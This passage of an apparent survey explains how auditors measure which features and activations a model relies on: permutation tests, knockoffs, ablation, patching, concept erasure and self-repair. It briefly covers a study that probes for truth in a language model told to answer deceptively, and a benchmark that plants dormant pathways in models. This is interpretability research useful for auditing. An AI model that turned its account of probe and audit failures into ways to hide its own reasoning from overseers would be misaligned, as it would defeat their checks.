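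In another simulation, eight features contributed equally to the outcome. Six of them formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and the other two were independent. Marginal shuffling ranked the independent features last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct, but an auditor who judged importance by the coefficients would expect all eight features to tie and would reject both rankings.

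The test gave less clear results when correlations were weaker. When a group's correlation was 0.25, the middle half of its p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 or a little higher, and marginal shuffling inflated its scores only slightly. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual 0.05 threshold, because even minor inflation can matter when several features have similar scores.

TRIP also fails when there are many features, because distances between points then become similar whether or not the shuffled feature depends on the others. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. For prostate cancer data, the researchers kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and condensed them into seven combined features. Some of these still showed signs of extrapolation, though there were only 34 test cases. Condensing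 also changes what the audit measures, because the scores then describe groups of genes rather than single genes.

TRIP measures how far a forest extrapolates from its training data. A forest may extrapolate far and still predict correctly, so a warning from TRIP does not show what the importance score should have been.

### Conditional sampling and knockoffs

Conditional sampling avoids impossible cases, but it needs a good model of how the features depend on one another, which may be hard to learn. If the auditor shuffles within groups of similar cases, close matches become rarer as the number of features grows, so the groups have to be wider. Zhu and Apley warn that the method may then require substantial extrapolation again. Foote and Krizanc say that conditional shuffling for forests works well with up to about 500 cases but becomes too slow as datasets grow.

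Conditional sampling also measures something different. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that, in Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature model, it lowers the correct score for X1 and X2 from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. This puts them below X7, which scores 0.044 even though its coefficient is half as large. Borgonovo and colleagues call these conditional scores the "ground truth", so by their standard even the linear model's marginal scores are wrong, although that model extrapolated correctly.

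Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations between different features. If an auditor replaces X2 with its knockoff, X̃2, the correlation with X1 stays the same. Ideally, X̃2 is uncorrelated with X2 itself, so that the replacement removes as much information as possible. Conditional predictive impact measures the feature's importance as the resulting rise in loss.

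Liang and colleagues proved that this ideal is impossible when two features are strongly correlated. Suppose X1 and X2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and each has correlation c with its own knockoff. Then

Var(X1 + X̃1 − X2 − X̃2) = 4 + 4c − 8ρ.

A variance can't be negative, so c must be at least 2ρ − 1. When ρ is below 0.5, c can be zero, but above 0.5 the knockoff has to be correlated with the original, by at least 0.8 when ρ is 0.9. This is why knockoff scores for the correlated pair fell sharply in the simulations once ρ passed 0.5, even with a correctly specified linear model.

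For model B, replacing X2 with this knockoff produces a mean squared change in output of ¼ × 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, close to the 0.095 from conditional sampling and far from the 0.5 from marginal sampling. Knockoffs keep the inputs plausible, but they understate the reliance on near-duplicate features, much as conditional sampling does. Liang and colleagues recommend conditional adjustments only for low to moderate correlations and suggest grouping strongly correlated features.

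### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues propose adjusting a feature's rank instead of its raw value. They convert every feature to a standard normal scale, so that its median becomes 0 and its extremes go to the tails. They then shuffle the errors from predicting the feature among cases, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe, and convert the results back to the original scale. Shuffling errors on the raw scale can produce values outside the feature's range, but this method can't.

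They prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features have a joint normal distribution after the conversion. Real data may not meet this condition. Pregnancy status, for instance, has only two values, so it does not convert neatly to a normal scale.

On the Boston Housing data, the restricted shuffle reduced ZN's score in the linear model from about 220 to 0.72, and the crime rate's from about 95 to 0.65. Access to highways and the property-tax rate became the most important features. However, knockoffs made on the same normal scale left ZN with a score of 54. Both methods are meant to prevent extrapolation, yet their scores for ZN differ by a factor of 75, so an auditor who reports only that the shuffle was "restricted" omits an essential detail, which is the method used.

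Borgonovo and colleagues also tested two scores based on accumulated local effects, the method of small changes that Zhu and Apley use. One, based on the squared rate of change in the output, gave X1 and X2 the same importance as X3, X4 and X5 even at a correlation of 0.9. The other gave values and rankings far from the conditional ones. Both scores depend on step size, and small steps can miss a sudden change in output away from the data, such as model C's switch to X2.

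### Retraining instead of extrapolating

Hooker and Mentch prefer to measure importance by training at least one more model, either of the outcome or of how the features depend on one another. In their ten-feature simulation, dropping a feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and redrawing it conditional on the other features gave similar rankings. All three methods avoid extrapolation but show the compensation effect, with lower scores for X1 and X2 when the two are correlated.

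The choice also matters on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. Someone choosing which data to collect could reasonably act on the second result. But like any retraining test, it doesn't show whether the original forest used temperature.

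## What does it show when information is removed from a model's activations?

A permutation test shuffles an input column, but a language model has no column for the truth of a statement or for signs that a prompt is a test. An auditor therefore often has to change such a feature by editing the activations that represent it. If the output changes, the model depends on whatever the edit altered. The edit may alter more than the feature, because other information can share the same directions, or it may miss part of the feature, because copies may remain elsewhere.

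### Ablation, patching and steering

In an ablation, the auditor replaces the output of one component with a fixed value. The component could be a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). The later layers run as usual, and the auditor compares the final output with the original. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the mean as slightly better, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

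Setting a neuron's activation to zero, called zero ablation, can push a model towards one answer instead of removing information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for the same statement made false. A value of 3 favours neither answer, but zero is well below the value for the false statement, so zero ablation would push the model towards "false". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places such edits on a scale where 1 is the original activation, 0 is the halfway value and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. Zeroing this neuron for the true statement is a dose of −3.

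A feature may also lie along a direction that combines many neurons. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the auditor can remove the direction with

h ← h − (h · v)v.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction from the activations of models that process both text and images. The direction was the difference between the average representations of text and of images. Removing it from Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logic problems rose by 5.6. They also removed 101 random directions, and none had a comparable effect. This control matters because almost any edit to a network can do some damage.

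Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run. To find where a model represents a landmark, for example, an auditor would:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other components and layers.

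The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch does not affect what they share, such as their language or the fact that they are about a location. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead show where the model represents the language.

Steering adds a direction while the model runs:

h ← h + βv,

where β sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent.

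### Needed or sufficient

These methods test two different claims about a representation:

| Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablation or concept erasure | Whether the behaviour needs the representation |
| Patching from an altered prompt into the original | Whether the behaviour needs the representation |
| Patching from the original prompt into an altered one | Whether the representation suffices to restore the behaviour |
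| Steering | Whether the direction suffices to change the behaviour |

Patching a signal "off" can give a different answer from patching it "on". In the fraud detector described earlier, where either of two copies of a signal sets off the alarm, patching one copy off makes it seem unnecessary, but patching one on shows that it suffices. A detector that required both signals would give the opposite results. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

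A late component can also suffice because it has already received the results of all the earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron recognises the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back the right answer, although the model normally needs the head as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it and that both effects carry over to new examples.

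### Erasing a concept

Removing one direction rarely removes everything a probe could use, because several directions may partly predict the same feature. Concept erasure aims to change the activations so that no probe of a given class can predict the feature. An early method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
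2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, which removes every direction that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

The researchers tested INLP on word embeddings that a linear classifier could sort into male-associated and female-associated words with perfect accuracy. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might still be able to use a feature after linear erasure.

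INLP also removes many directions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes as little as possible, based on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the feature. This is equivalent to every activation having zero covariance with the feature. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest average squared change:

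r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here x is the list of activations for one input and E[X] is their average. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. This is called whitening.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the feature.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from x.

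For a numerical feature, the guarantee covers linear predictions with squared error. If the feature is an exact linear function of the activations, LEACE subtracts from each activation the amount that a regression on the feature would predict.

The guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole and may not hold within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender could be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes LEACE's overall guarantee from one that holds within each group of a task.

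### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether probe accuracy predicts how much a model needs a feature. They removed six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from the final layer of the language model BERT. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

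| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across six properties, there was almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much removing it hurt BERT. Probes detected the start and end of phrases far better than guessing, which would have been right about 59% of the time, but removing these properties did not hurt BERT. The probe for grammatical relations was the least accurate of the six, yet removing that property did the most damage.

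This was an influential demonstration that a high probe score does not establish that a model uses the information, but six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. The edits also differed greatly in size. Removing phrase endings took out 22 directions, whereas removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the layer's 768. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so most of the effect may have come from losing so many dimensions. The result for phrases also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase endings lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

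*LEACE* repeated part of the study with a more precise edit. To remove part-of-speech information, INLP reduced the dimension of BERT's activations by 360, and a probe could still do slightly better than guessing. LEACE reduced the dimension by 17. The layer where BERT appeared to rely most on the information also depended on the method. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

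### Erasing X2 from models A and B

Even ideal linear erasure can lead to the wrong conclusion about which information a model uses. In the two-model example, X1 and X2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Model A outputs X1, and model B outputs (X1 + X2)/2. Suppose an auditor treats X1 and X2 as activations and applies LEACE to erase X2.

LEACE subtracts from each activation the part that X2 predicts. For X2, this is all of it. For X1, it is 0.9 × X2. The edited activations are therefore

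(X1 − 0.9X2, 0).

Model A now outputs X1 − 0.9X2. Its output has shifted by 0.9X2, a mean squared change of 0.9² = 0.81, although model A never reads X2. Model B's output shifts by (0.9X2 + X2)/2 = 0.95X2, a mean squared change of about 0.90. If the auditor sets X2 to zero and leaves X1 alone, model A's output doesn't change, and model B's shifts by X2/2, a mean squared change of 0.25.

INLP is worse in this example. Its first probe reads X2 directly, so the first round removes X2. But X1 still predicts X2, so the second round removes X1 too, and both models then output zero. The table compares these edits with patching in X2 from another case chosen at random, which is the same as a marginal shuffle. The last two columns show how well a linear probe could recover the original features from the edited ones.

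| Edit | Change in A | Change in B | R² for X2 | R² for X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X2 to zero | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Patch X2 from another case | 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Erase X2 with LEACE | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Erase X2 with INLP | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring accuracy instead of the change in output would make the problem worse. LEACE raises both models' mean squared error by about 0.81, so an auditor would conclude that both models depend on X2 equally.

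The LEACE results also repeat the decoding results. Earlier, X2 was decodable from model A's output with an R² of 0.81 and from model B's with an R² of 0.95. Multiplying each R² by the variance of that model's output (1 and 0.95) gives the changes that LEACE produces, 0.81 and 0.90. When the output is linear and the activations determine a feature exactly, erasing that feature removes the part of the output that it predicts, whether or not the model uses the feature.

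*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE, which preserves the activations' covariance with the task's correct answers. It does not help here, because to keep the covariance with Y while removing all covariance with X2, it has to replace X1 with (X1 − 0.9X2)/0.19, which changes model A's output by a mean square of about 4.3.

Steering can mislead in the same way. When X2 is one unit higher, X1 is 0.9 units higher on average, so a direction based on differences in averages is (0.9, 1). Adding this direction raises model A's output by 0.9, even though adding one unit to X2 alone would have no effect.

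LEACE is working as intended here, because its purpose is to prevent linear prediction of a feature. If a lender wants scores that do not correlate with race, the method has to remove information from proxies as well. But the resulting change in the scores does not show that the original model used race itself.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, distinguish two requirements for an edit. It is complete if it fully changes the representation of the intended feature, and selective if it leaves other features alone. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.)

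To measure completeness, the researchers train a separate "validation" probe and apply it to the edited activations. They then compare the probabilities it gives with the ones a perfect edit would produce:

completeness = 1 − d,

where d is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an edit should change a singular subject to a plural one and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If an edit should remove the information, the probe should give each option a probability of 0.5. If it still gives "singular" 0.8, the distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.4. Selectivity is calculated similarly from how little the probe's predictions for other features change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

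The researchers tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The feature to edit was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the edit was supposed to leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. These are the results for BERT's final layer:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
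| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the activations across each classifier's boundary instead of removing the classifier's direction. It was the most reliable method in the last three layers, while nonlinear swaps were better in the first nine. More reliable edits also tended to damage BERT's choice of verb more, so a less reliable edit could make an auditor underestimate how much the model uses the information.

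The low completeness of INLP and RLACE doesn't prove that BERT could still read the subject's number. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no ordinary sentence produces activations with the number removed. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probe may perform badly on such unfamiliar activations. They did not test LEACE, but it would have the same problem. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied these measures to larger models, including Llama-3-8B, and reports perfect completeness for a new method, HDMI.

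In the two-model example, setting X2 to zero is perfectly selective because it leaves X1 unchanged. Whether it is complete depends on how the auditor trains the validation probe. On ordinary data, a probe can still predict X2 from X1 with an R² of 0.81, so the edit looks incomplete. LEACE looks complete, but it leaves only 19% of the variance in X1 recoverable.

Canby and colleagues avoid this conflict by training validation probes on data in which the two features are independent. If the auditor did the same here, the probe for X2 would depend only on X2 and the probe for X1 only on X1. Setting X2 to zero would then count as both complete and selective, and LEACE would fail on selectivity, which matches what is known about the features each model uses. But this approach requires examples in which the features vary separately, and the auditor has to know which correlated features to check.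 This is harder in a network's activations than in a table, where X1 and X2 are separate columns, because activations have no labels to distinguish a second copy of the feature from a different feature that correlates with it.

### Direct comparisons of probes and interventions

Two studies each ran both probes and interventions on the same network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, introduced in the first section, used a 12-layer vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. The network had a token for each patch of the image and a summary token that collected information from the whole image. The researchers made pairs of images that differed by one or more objects, copied a token from the run on one image into the same layer of the run on the other, and recorded whether the predicted count changed.

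In one test, the researchers took an object that appeared in both images and copied its middle-layer token from a run with two objects into a run with one. The prediction changed from 1 to 2 even though the patch had not added an object, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Yet probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from object tokens, but those tokens no longer affected the prediction. Similarly, a probe could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

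The middle-layer patches did not transfer an exact count. When the source image had three objects, patching one object's token into an image containing only that object raised the prediction from 1 to 2, never to 3. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* acknowledges that patching shows that a token affects the prediction but not what information in the token is responsible. The final-layer result is less surprising than it sounds because, in a standard vision transformer, the prediction comes from the summary token alone, so object tokens cannot affect it after the last exchange of information between tokens.

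The second study, *Decodability is Not Causality* by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively while judging factual statements as true or false. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of the probe's direction mattered. This separate network approximates a list of activations as a sum of a few components from a set of 16,384.

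They ranked the components in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each component aligned with the probe, and the other measured how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the component. Only two components were in the top 16 of both rankings. The researchers then took longer lists, subtracted selected groups of components from the activations and counted how often the answer switched between "true" and "false":

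- Components high in both rankings switched 13% of answers when the group had 16 components, and 27% when it had 54.
- Components high only in the probe's ranking switched 6%.
- Random components switched 1%.

Removing the components that only the probe weighted heavily mainly affected the probe, shifting its score about five times as much as removing the shared components did. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the switches between them were not a sign that its output had broken down.

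The difference between shared and probe-only components is probably smaller than it appears in the headline figures. When the researchers chose components using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared components switched 12.2% of answers and probe-only components switched 8.5%. The shared components also had an advantage because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer. That does not fully explain their effect, since components selected for that influence alone switched only 5.4% of answers.

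The study supports the narrow conclusion that alignment with a useful probe is a poor guide to which components the model uses. The evidence comes mainly from one layer of one model. Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the study does not show that the model ignored that direction. The edits also did not make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 switches were from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell.

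### When removal changes nothing

Removing information may have no effect on a model's output even if the model was using it. Linear erasure can leave the information in nonlinear form, and later layers can recover it from other tokens or components. The effects of removing several components can also offset each other. In the study of the truth probe, removing the 96 highest-ranked shared components switched 31% of answers, but removing all 126 switched only 10%, because removing the last 30 had the opposite effect.

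Later parts of the network can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer than before. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so makes the network more likely to learn backups.

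Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Ablating a head often reduces that size, so the division makes everything else larger.

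When a model partly compensates for removed information, the removal usually still has some effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the Hydra effect that found compensation of about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original contribution visible. An auditor with a small sample could still mistake that for no effect.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that compensate for damage were already active as counterweights, which oppose part of the original signal, and are not backups that switch on afterward. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 3. Ablating the neuron also stops the counterweight's subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, this is a self-repair of 1, although nothing has replaced the neuron's function.

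To test this, the researchers gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons while four language models judged factual statements. A backup that switches on should respond little until the signal is mostly gone, whereas a counterweight's response should change linearly with the signal. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a reliable linear response, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

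The dispute matters for interpreting an ablation. If the compensation comes from a counterweight, the fall of 3 is the neuron's net effect in the intact model. If a backup takes over, the fall underestimates how much the neuron was contributing.

### Joint ablation

Removing several components together can reveal backups that single ablations miss, such as the second copy of the signal in the fraud detector. The interaction between components a and b is

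effect(a and b) − effect(a) − effect(b),

which is zero when their effects simply add up and positive when each covers for the other.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help to write the correct name. On sentences of this type, the model scores the correct name an average of 2.57 higher than the other name. Ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all 11 together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

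Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Gong and colleagues instead start with a known group of important heads, S. They measure the effect of ablating every other head individually, first with S intact and then with S removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main component is removed.

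The method depends on starting with the right group. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The result also doesn't show whether the other heads are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their linear rule, all as counterweights.

Joint ablation tests components, so an auditor asking about a feature needs to remove it everywhere the model might read it. *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the feature at the first layer, runs the next layer on the edited activations, fits a new eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting the erasers in order matters because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

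Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise eraser called SAL raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting words from their frequencies alone. *LEACE* attributes the difference between the two erasers to SAL's damage to other features. The 1.73 figure may include some of that damage too, since erasing X2 also changed model A. Editing the activations in more places makes a copy of the information less likely to survive, but also moves them further from those the model ordinarily produces.

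## Can an intervention succeed through a mechanism the model never normally uses?

An edit to a model's activations can produce exactly the output an auditor predicted and still mislead the auditor about how the model works. The edit can create a state that no input would produce. The later layers still compute an output from that state, possibly using neurons that are inactive on every real input.

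### How patched activations leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching one coordinate at a time can have this effect. Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one with the vertical coordinate of the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

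√(r² + r²) = r√2,

about 41% further out than the edge.

Almost any other shape has the same problem. Patching is certain to stay inside the natural region only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. Shuffling the columns of a table can also create impossible cases unless the same condition holds.

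Grant and colleagues also compared edited activations with natural ones for three methods on Llama language models. Mean-difference patching shifts activations by the average difference between two conditions, and a sparse autoencoder replaces them with its own approximation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a change of coordinates so that patching along chosen directions makes the model answer as the auditor's hypothesis predicts. The researchers used earth mover's distance, which is the average distance points must move to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

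### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from natural activations, or divergences, make no difference. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh,

so adding v has no effect on anything computed from Wh. Such directions make up the null space of W. Grant and colleagues call divergence of this kind harmless for most claims about what the later computation does.

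They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. An edit that works through a hidden pathway still shows that editing those activations can control the output, but it is poor evidence that the model normally produces the output that way.

Their worked example has four activations and three units:

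- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network computes its units from an activation vector and chooses class A if the units' sum is positive. The natural activation vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit 3 is zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to either class B vector switches the answer to A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the switch comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural case activates. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it comes from unit 1, which class A cases also use. An auditor who counted only successful switches would miss that the first one relied on a normally inactive unit.

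A divergence can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and an extra context value. After the edit, the network outputs A when that value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher, although natural cases never lead to C when the value is below 1. Testing the edit only at values below 0.75 would make it look safe.

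### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can seem to locate a feature in a place that the model doesn't use. Their simplest network takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + h₃ = x.

Here h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. h₂ could change the output but is dormant because it is always zero. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

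Suppose an auditor patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch changes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ instead would give the same output, although the auditor's patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. To answer "Mary", the model uses information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP, a part of the network that processes each token separately, contributes little to this task. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. They measured how much patching reduced the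 right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
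| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means ignored by the three later attention heads that do most of the work of copying the name.

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a disconnected part, meaning one that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two components exchanging a feature, partly because MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, disconnected directions span at least 2,304 of an MLP's 3,072 dimensions.

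In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but consider it a fact about distributed representations, not an illusion. They also consider the evidence from real language models weak. They argue that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding no relevant structure, and that a preference can shrink by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects this large would together switch the answer.

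Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the other fact's answer.

Their main technical objection is that h₃, the one hidden value that carries the signal in the simple network, also fails the test for an illusion. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, that calculation omits the rescaling to length 1 that an ordinary patch along a direction includes. With rescaling, the output is 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it, so neither version of the test distinguishes it from h₃ in this network.

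Patching the whole MLP provides further evidence for the GPT-2 result. This replaces everything the MLP holds about name order, regardless of how its directions are divided, and it did not push the model towards the wrong name. The MLP could still contain two signals that cancel out, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, but they think near-exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. The evidence supports the claim that editing the MLP direction can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction to track name order.

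### A benchmark with planted pathways

Disputes like this are hard to settle because nobody knows the true mechanism in a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

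Each planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u · z(x) − b),

where z(x) is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction, and b is slightly larger than u · z(x) for any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on every benchmark prompt and doesn't change the model's answers. If an intervention pushes z(x) past the threshold, the unit affects the choice of word. By switching the planted units off, Liu and Chen could tell whether a successful intervention had needed them.

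The experiments included about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. Some pathways used new units, while others pushed either one or 64 existing neurons outside their usual range. The hardest kind to detect spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

One way to look for hidden pathways is to measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test of what happens in later layers:

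1. For natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run, record the range of each later neuron, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the edited run, but clamp every later neuron to its recorded range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, as a fraction of the typical preference in natural runs.

A variant first moves each later layer's activations towards a local approximation of the natural ones. The table shows how well each method identified successes that depended on planted pathways. Each range gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across models, tasks and types of pathway, where 0.5 is chance.

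| Detector | Some neurons leave their range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local approximation, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

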